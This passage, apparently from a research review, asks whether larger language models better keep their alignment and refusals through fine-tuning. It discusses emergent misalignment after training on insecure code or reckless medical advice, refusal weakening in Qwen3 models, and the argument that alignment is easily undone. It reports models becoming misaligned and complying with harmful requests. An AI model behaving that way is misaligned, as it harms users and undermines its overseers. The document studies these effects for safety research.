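Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the opposite trend over a much wider range of sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure or insecure code. For the open models, they used the same data, number of passes and LoRA rank, but set the learning rate separately for each. They compared how each pair of models completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about being betrayed by someone the speaker trusted. The gap between the insecure and secure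 versions tended to be bigger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because the correlation for code depends on models with 200 billion parameters or more, and the largest Gemma 2 model has only 27 billion. But they disagree about at least one model, gpt-oss 20B. Insecure code made it much more misaligned than secure code did in Minegishi and colleagues' test, but slightly less misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's. The choice of questions or judge can evidently reverse a result.

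Width does not explain the trend in the larger models either. Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs. Qwen3-235B has a width of 4,096, the same as Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-70B is twice as wide but became misaligned in only one run. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are both mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so they do less computation per answer than their total size suggests.

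The timing of misalignment also fits poorly with the capacity view. In the open models that became misaligned after training on code, misalignment appeared only after they had learned an average of 93% of the task. If the new skill had displaced aligned behaviour, we would expect more of the damage to occur while the models were learning it. Misalignment appeared much earlier in training on medical advice, perhaps because that data already resembled the behaviour in the test.

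### Refusals in the Qwen3 series

Cao and colleagues' frozen probes detected harm in every model they fine-tuned, including three ordinary Qwen3 models and one mixture of experts. All four received the same training, with the same learning rate and LoRA rank. For the runs that weakened refusal, the table shows retention, which is the share of the probe's original separation that remains after training, measured at the template's last token.

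| Model | Width | Layers | Harmful compliance | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 36 | 23–34% | 0.44–0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 40 | 13–36% | 0.35–0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 64 | 13–22% | 0.57–0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 2,048 | 48 | 11–22% | 0.41–0.50 |

The 32B model kept the most separation, which fits the idea that size protects refusal, but extra width wasn't the reason. The 14B model is just as wide as the 32B, yet it did no better than the narrower 8B model. The mixture-of-experts model complied with fewer harmful requests than the 8B model, although it is only half as wide.

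The 32B model's extra layers may have helped protect refusal. Its chat training may have helped too, because Qwen's developers put it through a longer series of training stages and trained the other three models mainly to imitate larger ones. LoRA may also affect a large model less, since a fixed-rank correction is a smaller share of its weights. The protection was partial, as refusal still weakened in 9 of the 32B model's 15 runs, the same number as for the 8B model.

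At the last token of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.04 in all four models. The smallest model had no visible shortage of room for recognising harm, so a larger model had little to improve on.

### Why larger models might spring back faster

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that increasing a model's size makes its alignment easier to undo. They use the term "elasticity", by analogy with a stretched spring, for an aligned model's tendency to return to its pre-training behaviour when trained further.

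Their argument treats a language model as a way to compress text. A text to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. They consider a model of limited size that has to compress a huge pre-training set, a small alignment set and an even smaller set of new data. As the new data grow, compression of the other two sets gets worse, and

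(loss of compression on alignment data) ≈ *k* × (loss of compression on pre-training data)

where *k* is the size of the pre-training set divided by the size of the alignment set. Suppose *k* is 10,000 and the new data add 0.0001 bits per token to the pre-training text. They then add roughly 1 bit per token to the alignment text, although the theory fixes this figure only up to a constant factor. A model of limited size does better overall by giving priority to the larger dataset.

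This resembles the capacity view, because rare material fares worse when resources are limited. But the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning normally uses only the new data. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and follow a particular statistical distribution. Because *k* depends on the amounts of data and not on the size of the model, the formula does not predict that larger models will be more elastic, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

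In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies at successive stages. They trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they took as evidence that models resist moving away from pre-training. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss may also be lower because answers from earlier copies are easier to predict.

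The researchers tested the return to old behaviour more directly by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended lower. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first and more slowly later.

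If extra room alone kept larger models safe, they should have deteriorated more slowly from the start. But the new data opposed the safety training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model learns a harmless skill. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn any new behaviour, including giving unsafe answers. A comparison with an unrelated new task could show whether larger models return to old behaviour unusually fast or learn everything faster.

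Another of their experiments varied the amount of pre-training while keeping model size fixed. It used versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. Versions with more pre-training lost their safe behaviour faster at first. Width and parameter count can't explain the difference, because they were the same in every version. The capacity view can explain it if longer pre-training fills the model with more features. The compression argument can also explain it, because more pre-training text raises *k*. Another possibility is that longer pre-training simply made the model quicker to learn from unsafe examples.

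Size and pre-training could therefore have opposing effects in a typical comparison. If a larger model was also trained on several times as much text, the extra pre-training could cancel any benefit from the extra room.

### Do larger models forget less in general?

Studies of ordinary skills give conflicting answers. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that fine-tuning could erase up to 80% of the progress small models had made in pre-training, while larger models kept more. It attributes the difference to capacity. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found that a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion when both learned to translate particular language pairs.

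But a large model may forget less because the same training changes it less. Researchers can allow for this by comparing models that have learned the new task equally well. *RL's Razor* (2025) did this with science questions and found the same tradeoff between new-task accuracy and general abilities at every size it tested. Larger models started with better general abilities but still lost a substantial part of them in reaching high accuracy on the new task.

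Two studies also found that size matters less than how the model is trained. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models from several families and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, though small models forgot more about how to cite sources. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) repeated its experiments on the larger Qwen2.5-14B and again found severe forgetting with poorly chosen settings and little or none with good ones, although both produced similar gains on the new task. The study concludes that limited capacity alone does not explain forgetting. Most of the losses were on tests that require a written answer, including two safety tests, and high learning rates caused the most forgetting.

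Comparisons between successive commercial models are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's cybersecurity tests, while results on its standard safety tests were mixed. If new skills regularly crowded out safety, we might expect the more capable model to do worse on most safety tests. But a developer can also change the safety training between releases, and better safety training could have offset a loss caused by the new skills.
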